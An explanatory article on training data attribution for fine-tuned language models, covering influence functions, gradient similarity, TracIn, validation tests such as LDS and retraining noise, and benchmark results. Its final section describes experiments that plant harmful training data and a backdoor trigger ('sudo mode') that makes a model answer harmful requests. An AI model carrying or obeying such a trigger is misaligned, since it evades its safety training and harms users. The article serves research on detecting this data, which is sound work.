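# Why influence functions and gradient similarity often miss the training data that matters in fine-tuned language models

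## What influence and gradient-similarity scores compute

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on one of the model's outputs. The direct way to measure this effect is to delete the example, retrain and compare the two models. That takes one training run per example, so researchers mostly use scores they can compute from a single trained model. *Influence functions*, the classical choice, come from robust statistics, where early work dealt with problems as small as 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning. *Gradient-similarity* scores need less computation because they omit the most computationally demanding part of the influence formula.

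Researchers now apply both kinds of score to large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, computed influence functions for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Results on fine-tuned models have often been disappointing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the scores on fine-tuning sets where they had good reason to know in advance which examples were responsible for the model's behavior, and the scores often failed to rank those examples highly. Most proposed explanations concern one step or assumption in the derivation of the scores, so the derivation comes first.

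### Fine-tuning, loss, gradient and Hessian

A language model is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the model on a huge body of general text, then *fine-tune* it by continuing to train it on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers they want.

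The *loss* on an example measures how badly the model predicts the example's answer. It is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. A token with probability 1 adds 0 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over the whole training set.

The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per trainable parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure, takes a few examples at a time and moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss on those examples. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, so its entries give the rate at which the gradient of that loss changes as the parameters move. A small move away from the minimum raises the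 training loss a lot in a direction of high curvature, while even a large move in a flat direction barely raises it.

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, and much of the work on attribution uses models fine-tuned with methods that need less. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix $B$ and a short wide matrix $A$. Their inner dimension $r$, called the rank, is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. The gradients and Hessian used for attribution then cover only the entries of $A$ and $B$, since no other weights changed during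 fine-tuning.

### From the weight of one example to a score

Write $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for the training examples and $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$. Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta).$$

Each example carries a weight of $1/n$ in that average. Give one of them, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$, and the best parameters shift to

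$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Now differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$. The parameters move, which changes both gradients, and the weight on $z_m$ changes as well:

$$\left[\nabla^2R(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

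At $\epsilon=0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes. With $H$ for the Hessian $\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ and $g_m$ for the gradient $\nabla\ell(z_m,\hat\theta)$, what remains is

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}g_m.$$

The example pushes the parameters in the direction opposite its gradient, and the inverse Hessian rescales the push. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where their losses are nearly flat, a small push moves the parameters far.

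The last step connects the parameters to the *query*, the test prompt and answer that someone wants to trace back to training data. The query's loss depends on $\epsilon$ only through the parameters, so by the chain rule it changes with $\epsilon$ at the rate $-g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m$, where $g_q$ is the query's gradient.

Published work disagrees on what to do with the minus sign. Koh and Liang keep it, so examples that help the query get negative scores, and both Li and colleagues and Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, follow them. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) turns the sign round, and Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, write the formula without it. From here on the influence score is

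$$\mathcal I(z_m,z_q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_m,$$

and a positive score marks an example whose presence lowers the query's loss. Anyone who reads the top of a list that follows the other convention gets the examples that hurt the query most.

Deleting an example reduces its weight from $1/n$ to zero, so $\epsilon=-1/n$. The predicted change in the query's loss is therefore $\frac1n\mathcal I(z_m,z_q)$. This estimates the leave-one-out effect, the change that retraining without the example would produce. In practice, one computes $H^{-1}g_q$, the slow step, once per query and then takes its dot product with every training gradient.

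### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and four training points, 1, 2, 3 and 6. The loss on a point $y$ is $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, so the best fit is the mean, $\theta=3$. The gradient for a point is $\theta-y$, which at the best fit is $-3$ for the point 6. The Hessian is 1.

Removing the 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 2, a change of $-1$, while the influence estimate of that change is $\frac14\cdot(-3)=-0.75$. For a query at 2, the gradient is $3-2=1$ and the score is $-3$, so the predicted change in the query's loss is also $-0.75$. The true loss falls from 0.5 to 0, a change of $-0.5$. The estimate correctly predicts that removing the 6 lowers the query's loss, but it is 50% too large.

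Two separate errors partly cancel. The first comes from setting $\epsilon=0$ in the bracket of the derivation, which ignores that deleting a point also removes its share of the curvature. Keeping the term gives a Hessian of $1-\frac14=\frac34$ and a shift of $-0.75/0.75=-1$, which is exact for this model. The second comes from treating the query's loss as linear. A shift of $-1$ would then lower the loss by 1, but the loss flattens as the fit approaches 2, so it actually drops by only $\frac12$.

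| Points removed | Change in fit, retrained | Change in fit, estimated | Change in query loss, retrained | Change in query loss, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 6, out of 4 points | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| One 6, out of 1,000 points (250 copies of each value) | −0.003003 | −0.003 | −0.0029985 | −0.003 |
| All 250 sixes, out of the same 1,000 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

For a single deletion, both errors shrink as the dataset grows. The missing curvature multiplies the estimated shift by $(n-1)/n$, making it 25% too small at four points and 0.1% too small at a thousand. The straight-line error scales with the square of the shift, so it shrinks too. But neither error shrinks if the deleted group remains the same *share* of the data, as the last row shows. That row adds up 250 individual scores, as the method implies for groups, since a first-order approximation in the example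 weights is equivalent to assuming that effects add, as Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK*.

If the query is at 3, exactly where the model already predicts it, its gradient is zero. Every training example therefore gets a score of zero, although deleting the 6 would raise the query's loss by 0.5. When a model fits a query almost perfectly, the query's gradient is close to zero and provides little information for the score.

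### Leaving out the Hessian

In the four-point fit the Hessian is 1, so dropping it changes nothing. In general, replacing $H$ with the identity matrix turns the influence score into the dot product $g_q^\top g_m$. This is gradient similarity, also called GradDot, gradient matching, or the Hessian-free score. A common variant divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients to get their cosine. The division affects the ranking because the dot product overrates some outlying training examples that have very large gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites Barshan and colleagues (2020) for this problem.

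The inverse Hessian can reverse a ranking even in a model with two parameters. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the query's gradient is $(1,1)$. Example A has gradient $(10,0)$ and example B has $(0,1)$. The dot product scores A at 10 and B at 1. With the inverse Hessian, A scores $10/100=0.1$ and B still scores 1, so B ranks first. A's larger gradient counts for less because the rest of the training set constrains the first parameter much more tightly than the second.

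When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of influence scores for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every image with the other label appeared harmful. In fact, many harmful images shared the test image's label. The model was convex with a well-behaved minimum, so the result shows that the Hessian adds information when the assumptions hold. The experiment did not test whether an *approximate* Hessian helps in a fine-tuned language model.

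*Damping* connects the two scores. The Hessian often has no stable inverse, for instance because some directions have no curvature, and the standard remedy is to add a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix and invert $H+\lambda I$ instead. Choe and colleagues show that this multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $h$ by $h/(h+\lambda)$, so directions with curvature much larger than $\lambda$ keep almost all of their contribution and those with curvature much smaller than $\lambda$ lose almost all of it. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, $H+\lambda I$ approaches a multiple of the identity, and the ranking becomes that of gradient similarity. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore change a ranking. In the two-parameter example, B ranks first when $\lambda$ is below 10, and A ranks first when it is above 10, as it does under gradient similarity. Kwon and colleagues,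 following earlier practice, set $\lambda$ for each layer to a tenth of the average squared gradient entry in that layer.

### TracIn

The dot product also has a justification of its own, one that needs no minimum. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from one step of stochastic gradient descent. If training uses example $z_m$ at step $t$ with step size $\eta_t$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta_t)$, and to first order the query's loss falls by

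$$\ell(z_q,\theta_t)-\ell(z_q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(z_q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta_t).$$

Summing this over all the steps that used $z_m$ gives the TracIn score. A positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss, which matches the sign convention above. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues compared the first-order estimates for single steps with the actual loss changes and found a correlation of 0.978.

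The full sum requires the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ instead:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z_m,z_q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z_q,\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla\ell(z_m,\theta_{t_i}).$$

This formula assumes that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant step size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that this simplification makes the scores somewhat less accurate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that it also has an advantage. TracInCP gives two identical training examples the same score, while the idealized step-by-step definition almost certainly gives them different scores because training reaches them at different times.

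Many users go further and keep only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to the ordinary gradient dot product. The last checkpoint is a questionable choice. In Garima and colleagues' digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the step-by-step score better than the last one, because late in training the loss has flattened and the gradients are small.

TracIn and influence functions also estimate different quantities. An influence function approximates the effect of deleting an example and retraining. TracIn divides the fall in the query's loss during one actual training run among the training examples. Garima and colleagues give the case of a training set that contains copies of an important example. Deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, but the copies together lowered the loss, and TracIn gives each of them credit. The two scores can therefore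 disagree on such data even when both are computed correctly.

### Making the computation affordable

With $p$ trainable parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Even a LoRA correction with four million parameters has a Hessian of 16 trillion entries. Practical methods therefore replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix built from first derivatives, and they usually treat the network's layers separately. Grosse and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and can't have negative curvature. Kwon and colleagues average the outer product of each training gradient with itself. The identity that justifies this substitution holds for answers sampled from the model's own predictions, but the training gradients are computed on the answers in the training set.

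Five methods recur in the experiments on language models.

- LiSSA, from *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016), never forms the inverse and approaches $H^{-1}v$ by repeating the update $r\leftarrow v+(I-H)r$ with an estimate of $H$ from a fresh random batch each time.
- DataInf averages the inverses of the damped single-example matrices instead of inverting their average, which gives a closed formula with no iteration.
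- EK-FAC, which George and colleagues published in 2018 and Grosse and colleagues later used to scale influence functions up to large language models, builds each layer's curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then re-estimates the curvature along the directions that these two define.
- TRAK compresses every gradient with a random projection and applies a standard deletion formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients.
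- LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, projects a layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them, so that the full gradient never has to exist in memory.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 projected dimensions, LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for an ordinary projection, according to Choe and colleagues. TRAK's logistic formula keeps the curvature correction from the worked example as a denominator. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues found they could drop this denominator without making the scores less predictive, as one would expect when each example is a tiny share of the data.

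### What the derivation assumes

The influence formula follows from four assumptions, and each of them supplies a candidate explanation for a ranking that misses the examples that matter.

The training loss must have a unique minimum with positive curvature in every direction, or $H$ has no inverse. The cross-entropy loss (the sum of negative log probabilities described above) is convex in the scores that the network outputs, but it need not be convex in the parameters, because the scores are not a linear function of them. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they justify applying the formula to language models on the ground that this loss is strongly convex. Without an added penalty on the size of the parameters, LoRA rules out a unique minimum, because doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the model unchanged. Damping makes the inversion possible again,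 but the result then answers a slightly different question.

Training must also have reached that minimum, because the derivation begins by setting the gradient to zero. Developers usually stop well before that point to save money and avoid overfitting.

The change in weight must be small. Deleting one example out of thousands is easily small enough, but deleting a group that makes up a quarter of a fine-tuning set is not, as the last row of the table showed.

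Finally, the training loss must be twice differentiable, and the target must be differentiable at least once. When Koh and Liang used the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which has a kink, the influence estimates were far too large. After they replaced the kink with a smooth curve, predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.95. For language models, the difficulty is with the target. It can be any smooth function of the parameters, such as the loss on a fixed answer or the score of a single token. But whether the model refuses a request, or which answer it writes when generating freely, is not a smooth function of the parameters, so the user has to choose a differentiable proxy for the behaviour before computing any scores.

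## Choosing a ground truth to test the scores against

A score can violate all four of these assumptions and still rank the training examples well, so judging it requires comparing its ranking with evidence from outside the derivation. Researchers use five kinds of test. Four measure a *counterfactual*, which is what the model would have done after training on different data. The fifth, retrieval, only checks whether the top-ranked examples come from a source that the tester already believes is responsible. A correctly computed score can pass one kind of test and fail another.

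| Test | What the tester changes | What the scores should match | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Removes one example from the dataset | The change in the query's loss | One run per example and seed |
| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Keeps a random part of the data, often half | The order of the retrained models' outputs | One run per subset and seed, shared by all queries |
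| Trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO) | Drops one example from one training step | The change in that run's final loss | One partial replay per example and step |
| Removal of the top-ranked examples | Removes the highest-scored examples together | A large change in the model's answers | One run per ranking, number removed and seed |
| Retrieval | Nothing | Membership of a planted group or a category | The original fine-tuning run |

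### Leave-one-out retraining

The influence formula was built to approximate the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the query's loss after retraining without a given example. The effect is positive for an example that helped, because the loss is higher without it. Retraining takes so much compute that the usual test correlates estimated with actual effects over only a small number of training examples and queries. Koh and Liang reported results for a single test point.

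Even two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the random seed sets the order of the batches and the starting value of any new parameters. This variation can be larger than the effect of one example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured it in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, using datasets small enough to cover every pair of training and test images. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained ten models with it and ten without it, took the last five checkpoints of each, and tested whether the difference in loss could be distinguished from the variation among the models. When each seed had different initial parameters, the average p-value was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on the photographs. When all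 the runs shared the same initial parameters and only the batch order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487.

Fine-tuning starts from a fixed pretrained model, so it looks more like the second case, although LoRA still initializes one of its two matrices randomly. But the closest setup to LoRA fine-tuning in these experiments, a vision transformer with LoRA layers, was also one of the noisiest. With only the batch order varying, its average p-value on the digits was 0.786, compared with 0.370 for a convolutional network with about as many trainable parameters.

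These p-values work better as a relative measure of noise than as exact probabilities. A well-calibrated test on pure noise would give p-values that average 0.5, so averages of 0.692 and 0.786 suggest that the test is too conservative. A likely reason is that it compares every model trained with the image to every model trained without it, including pairs with different seeds. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of images whose effect stood out from the noise across seeds, and they recommend testing attribution methods on those, though finding them requires the same compute-intensive retraining.

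Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, conclude that leave-one-out is noisy rather than broken. They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and judge a method by how well it predicts the shift in that distribution when data is removed. A low correlation with a few retrained models therefore doesn't show that the method failed. They also report that common methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. On its own, this is weak evidence for the methods, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution, so predicting no change would also come close.

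Under the distributional view, a test must also choose which change in the distribution of predictions to measure. Most tests leave this choice implicit, and almost every test in use measures only the change in the average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different point hardly changed the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

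### The linear datamodeling score

The LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, avoids tiny effects by changing a lot of data at once. The tester draws random subsets of the training data, retrains on each, and predicts each retrained model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS for a query is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, which compares only their ranks. The reported figure is the average over many queries.

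Suppose a fine-tuning set has four examples, A to D, with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for some query. A positive score here means the example lowers the loss, so the output is the log-probability of the query's answer.

| Half kept | Summed score | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 1 | 1 | −2.0 | 1 |
| B, D | 2 | 2 | −1.4 | 3 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | −1.6 | 2 |
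| A, D | 4 | 4 | −0.9 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences $d_j^2$ add up to 2. With $M=4$ subsets,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot 2}{4\cdot 15}=0.8.$$

A random ranking would reach a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders do so. Real tests therefore need many more subsets. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 random halves of the training set. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries, with confidence intervals that account for the choice of subsets.

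Using few subsets also biases the measured LDS, usually toward zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that with $M$ subsets, the expected error is $3(\tau-\rho)/(M+1)$, where $\rho$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which is usually closer to zero. If the outputs are normally distributed and the true LDS is 0.48, four subsets give 0.39 on average and 50 give 0.47. Averaging over more queries doesn't remove this bias, but a correction based on the same formula does. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected ones from 96.

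An LDS misses some properties of a ranking no matter how many subsets the tester uses. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding up individual scores can lose effects that examples have only in combination. Because only ranks count, a method can also overstate every effect a hundredfold without lowering its LDS. The LDS reflects the whole list of training examples, so many examples with small effects can outweigh the few top-ranked ones that a user will read. Finally, each retrained model used half the data, and an example may matter more to it than to the full model.

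### The ceiling that retraining noise sets

Retraining noise affects the LDS too. Write $F(S)$ for the output on subset $S$ averaged over all possible seeds. A single run gives $F(S)$ plus noise. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of $F$ across subsets. Two runs with different seeds share $F$ but not the noise, so across subsets they correlate at $1/(1+\lambda)$. A method that predicts $F$ perfectly correlates with the average of $R$ runs at

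$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

If two runs correlate at 0.5, then $\lambda=1$, and the perfect method scores about 0.71 against one run and about 0.89 against the average of four. These are Pearson correlations. For normally distributed outputs, the Spearman ceilings are nearly the same, at 0.69 and 0.89.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in three settings, using thousands of retrained models in each. The other columns below follow from the formulas.

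| Model and data | $\lambda$ (median over queries) | Correlation of two runs | Ceiling, one run | Ceiling, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering dataset | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

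The fine-tuned language models are much less noisy than the image classifier, presumably because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. The GPT-2 figure is also low because its runs used the same seeds for every subset, and a seed effect that shifts all subsets equally can't change their order. Noise therefore can't explain much of a poor result on these models. EK-FAC's five-seed LDS of 0.46 on GPT-2 is far below the ceiling.

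The effect of a single example can still be much smaller than the seed noise. The BERT experiment trained on random halves of 50,000 examples. If the effects add up and are all the same size, and half of the examples help while half hurt, the standard deviation of the outputs across random halves is about 112 times the effect of one example, and the seed noise is about 49 times that effect. Reducing the noise to the size of one effect would take an average over roughly 2,400 runs. Real effects are uneven, so a few examples should be detectable with far fewer runs.

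For a fixed budget, using more seeds per subset means using fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues avoid much of this trade-off by estimating the noise variance from as few as two seeds per subset and correcting for it. Their method matched the accuracy of the standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The scores are also noisy because they come from one trained model and sometimes from a random projection. Averaging them over several independently trained models usually raises the LDS. Someone with only one fine-tuned model can't do this, so an LDS for averaged scores may overstate how well the method will work for them.

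### Replaying one run

The LDS concerns the average model that a dataset produces, but a person auditing a model usually cares about that particular model. TSLOO measures an example's effect within a single training run. The tester takes a recorded run, drops one example from the update at one step, and replays the remaining steps with the same batches. TSLOO is the final query loss in the replay minus the final query loss in the original run. The test is again the rank correlation between these differences and the scores. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Hara and colleagues (2019).

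An example's TSLOO can depend on when training reaches it. For instance, a one-parameter model with loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$ might start at $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.5. If training visits the point 2 and then the point 4, $\theta$ moves to 1 and then to 2.5. Dropping the 4 leaves it at 1, a shift of 1.5. If training visits the 4 first, $\theta$ ends at 2, and dropping the 4 shifts it by only 1. Neither leave-one-out averaged over seeds nor an LDS can detect this difference.

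Both runs use the same random choices, so seed noise doesn't affect the comparison. Rounding errors and slight unpredictability in GPU arithmetic still do, but Deng and colleagues found that these effects were small relative to the total error of the scores they tested.

TSLOO measures only the effect of dropping an example from a single training step, though. If fine-tuning passes over the data three times, the other two exposures remain. Replaying the training also requires the batch order, learning rates and optimizer state, which outsiders rarely have. And a low correlation with TSLOO doesn't prove that an ordinary influence function is bad at estimating what it is designed to estimate, since its derivation concerns the minimum of the loss and ignores how training got there. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is yet another target, which keeps the adjusted model close to the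 current one.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

A more direct test is to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain and check whether the behaviour goes away. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, did this on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark for tracing facts to training documents. They removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds each time and measured how far factual accuracy fell. This test is useful because the removed group can be large enough for its effect to exceed the noise, and because the outcome measured can be the model's behaviour, such as whether it answers correctly, instead of its loss.

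The result depends heavily on how many examples the tester removes. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact and the tester removes 20 of them. The retrained model may well learn the fact from the other 30, so even a flawless list of influential examples would produce no drop. The brittleness test, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses alongside the LDS, addresses this by counting how many top-ranked examples the tester must remove before the prediction flips.

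Removing any data may hurt a model, so a drop in performance after removing the top-scored examples means little without a control run that removes the same number at random. The test also doesn't check the scores of examples below the cutoff, including those that make the model worse on the query. Finally, the effect of removing a group may differ from the sum of its members' individual effects, so the examples with the largest individual effects may not form the group with the largest joint effect.

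### Retrieving examples from a known source

Retrieval tests are popular for large models because they need no retraining. The most convincing ones plant information that the model could not have had before. Yu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the language model Qwen3.5-4B on made-up facts. In one task, a function with a new name always returns the same new token. They asked the model about each function in a format that did not appear in the documents stating the facts. They measured Recall@N, which is the share of the N documents stating a fact that appear among the N highest-ranked documents.

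The planted documents are the only possible source of the answer, so removing all of them should stop the model from giving it. But if 50 documents state a fact, the true leave-one-out effect of each is probably close to zero, as it is for duplicate copies of an example. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly could therefore rank these documents low and fail the retrieval test.

Documents outside the planted group can also have real effects. Yu and colleagues added distractors, which use the same sentence format as the queries but describe irrelevant functions. The test counts a distractor ranked above a planted document as an error. Yet training on the query's format may well lower the query's loss, since the planted documents avoid that format. A distractor's high score could therefore correctly reflect its effect on the loss without helping to find the fact.

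Other retrieval tests count a training example as correct if it belongs to the query's category, for example if both are arithmetic problems. This is weaker evidence because nobody has shown that the examples in the category caused the answer. A method can also recognize a category from its vocabulary or layout alone.

### Three baselines

A text-search formula can pass a retrieval test without access to the model, and it would return the same list for a model that never saw the data. Any test therefore needs baselines that show how far one can get without gradients. *BM25* scores a document $d$ for a query $q$ by the words they share:

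$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar L\right)}.$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is how often word $w$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is the document's length, and $\bar L$ is the average document length. The weight $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger when fewer documents contain $w$. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much long documents are penalized. A made-up function name occurs in very few documents, so it gets a large weight, and BM25 ranks the planted documents highly. If a gradient score does no better than BM25, the test provides no evidence that the score detects more than shared words.

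*RepSim* uses only the model's activations. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) represents each text by the final layer's hidden state (the list of numbers the layer outputs) at the last non-padding token. The score is the dot product of the two texts' vectors, or their cosine similarity in other versions. This needs one forward pass per text and no gradients. The choice of layer and token matters because a vector from the end of a long document may hold little information about a fact near its beginning. A poor result for this version therefore doesn't rule out others. It is also useful to run RepSim on the pretrained model. If it retrieves the planted documents equally well before fine-tuning, it is measuring resemblance rather than anything the model learned from them.

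*Random selection* is the minimum baseline. With 50 facts and the same number of documents for each, a random ranking has an expected Recall@N of 2%, which falls to 1% when distractors double the number of documents.

Two methods can get equal results without being interchangeable. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven LoRA-fine-tuned models and found little agreement between the full rankings based on gradients, activations and shared words.

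### What a tester should record

The record should state the target first, because a result on one target is weak evidence about another, and a paper can use more than one. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) tested compressed influence scores on GPT-2 against retrained models. For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they tested only how well the compressed scores reproduced uncompressed EK-FAC scores. That is a fair test of the compression, but compressed scores would also pass if they accurately reproduced a wrong ranking. The record should also give the exact output (loss, log-probability or accuracy), the queries, and whether the target is for one run or an average.

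The number of seeds determines the noise ceiling. With two or more seeds per subset, a tester can estimate that ceiling and report it beside the result. It also matters whether all subsets shared the same seeds and how many trained models went into the scores. The tester should state the number and size of the subsets for an LDS, or the number of examples removed for a removal test.

Vary and colleagues clearly document that their GPT-2 experiment used the negative loss on 481 validation documents, 400 random halves of 4,656 training chunks, 20 seeds per half, and scores from up to ten models. They compare four gradient-based methods but include no BM25 or RepSim baseline. That is reasonable for a paper about the test itself, but it leaves open whether computing gradients improves on methods that don't need them.

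## How large the gap is in fine-tuned language models

Some of the worst results for gradient-based scores come from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned the chat models Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on datasets made of labelled groups. For each query, they checked whether the scores ranked training examples from the matching group highest. They compared three gradient-based scores, the plain gradient dot product, LiSSA and DataInf, with RepSim. RepSim did better than all three on both models, in every version of every task.

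### The three tasks

The first task is to find harmful training data. The harmful examples are 20 requests from AdvBench, a collection of prompts that a safe model should refuse, with answers from TinyLlama, a small model without safety training. The benign examples come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The queries are other harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answers. Harmful examples make up 50%, 25% and 8% of the three training mixtures. The text of the December 2024 preprint gives 20, 120 and 240 benign examples for these mixtures, but its results table gives 20, 60 and 230. The table is probably right, because its counts match its percentages.

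The second task is to sort ordinary examples into categories, using three datasets. Emotion has 750 training sentences that each express one of five emotions. Grammars has 900 examples of ten ways to transform a sentence, such as reversing its words or doubling every consonant. MathQA has 900 arithmetic problems built from ten templates, one of which is about how many slices of a pizza are left.

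The third task uses backdoors. The model learns to refuse harmful requests unless they end with a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode". Li and colleagues built versions with one, three and five triggers, and counted a training example as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query.

*Accuracy* is the share of queries for which the top-ranked training example belongs to the right group. The random-ranking column shows the accuracy expected from the group sizes alone. For the backdoor rows, this figure rests on the assumption that the requests without a trigger form one more group of equal size, as the dataset's description suggests.

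| Accuracy (%) | Random ranking | Llama2, gradient-based | Llama2, RepSim | Mistral, gradient-based | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 50 | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 | 82.5–92.5 | 100 |
| Harmful data, 25% | 25 | 29.2–52.5 | 97.5 | 7.5–35.0 | 98.3 |
| Harmful data, 8% | 8 | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 | 10.0–21.2 | 96.0 |
| Emotion | 20 | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 | 35.5–43.8 | 92.2 |
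| Grammars | 10 | 14.0–39.0 | 100 | 32.0–54.1 | 100 |
| MathQA | 10 | 98.0–99.0 | 100 | 94.0–96.0 | 100 |
| One trigger | 50 | 72.0–73.0 | 100 | 79.0–82.0 | 100 |
| Three triggers | 25 | 32.7–52.0 | 100 | 31.0–39.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 17 | 26.0–42.6 | 100 | 16.3–20.0 | 95.7 |

Performance in the harmful-data rows falls partly because harmful examples become rarer, which makes a random ranking do worse too. But on Llama2 the gradient-based methods end up doing worse than random, and the dot product puts a harmful example first for only one query in a thousand, which noise alone wouldn't cause. Some benign examples must be repeatedly taking the top place, perhaps because their gradients are unusually large. Li and colleagues did not test cosine similarity, which could have checked this.

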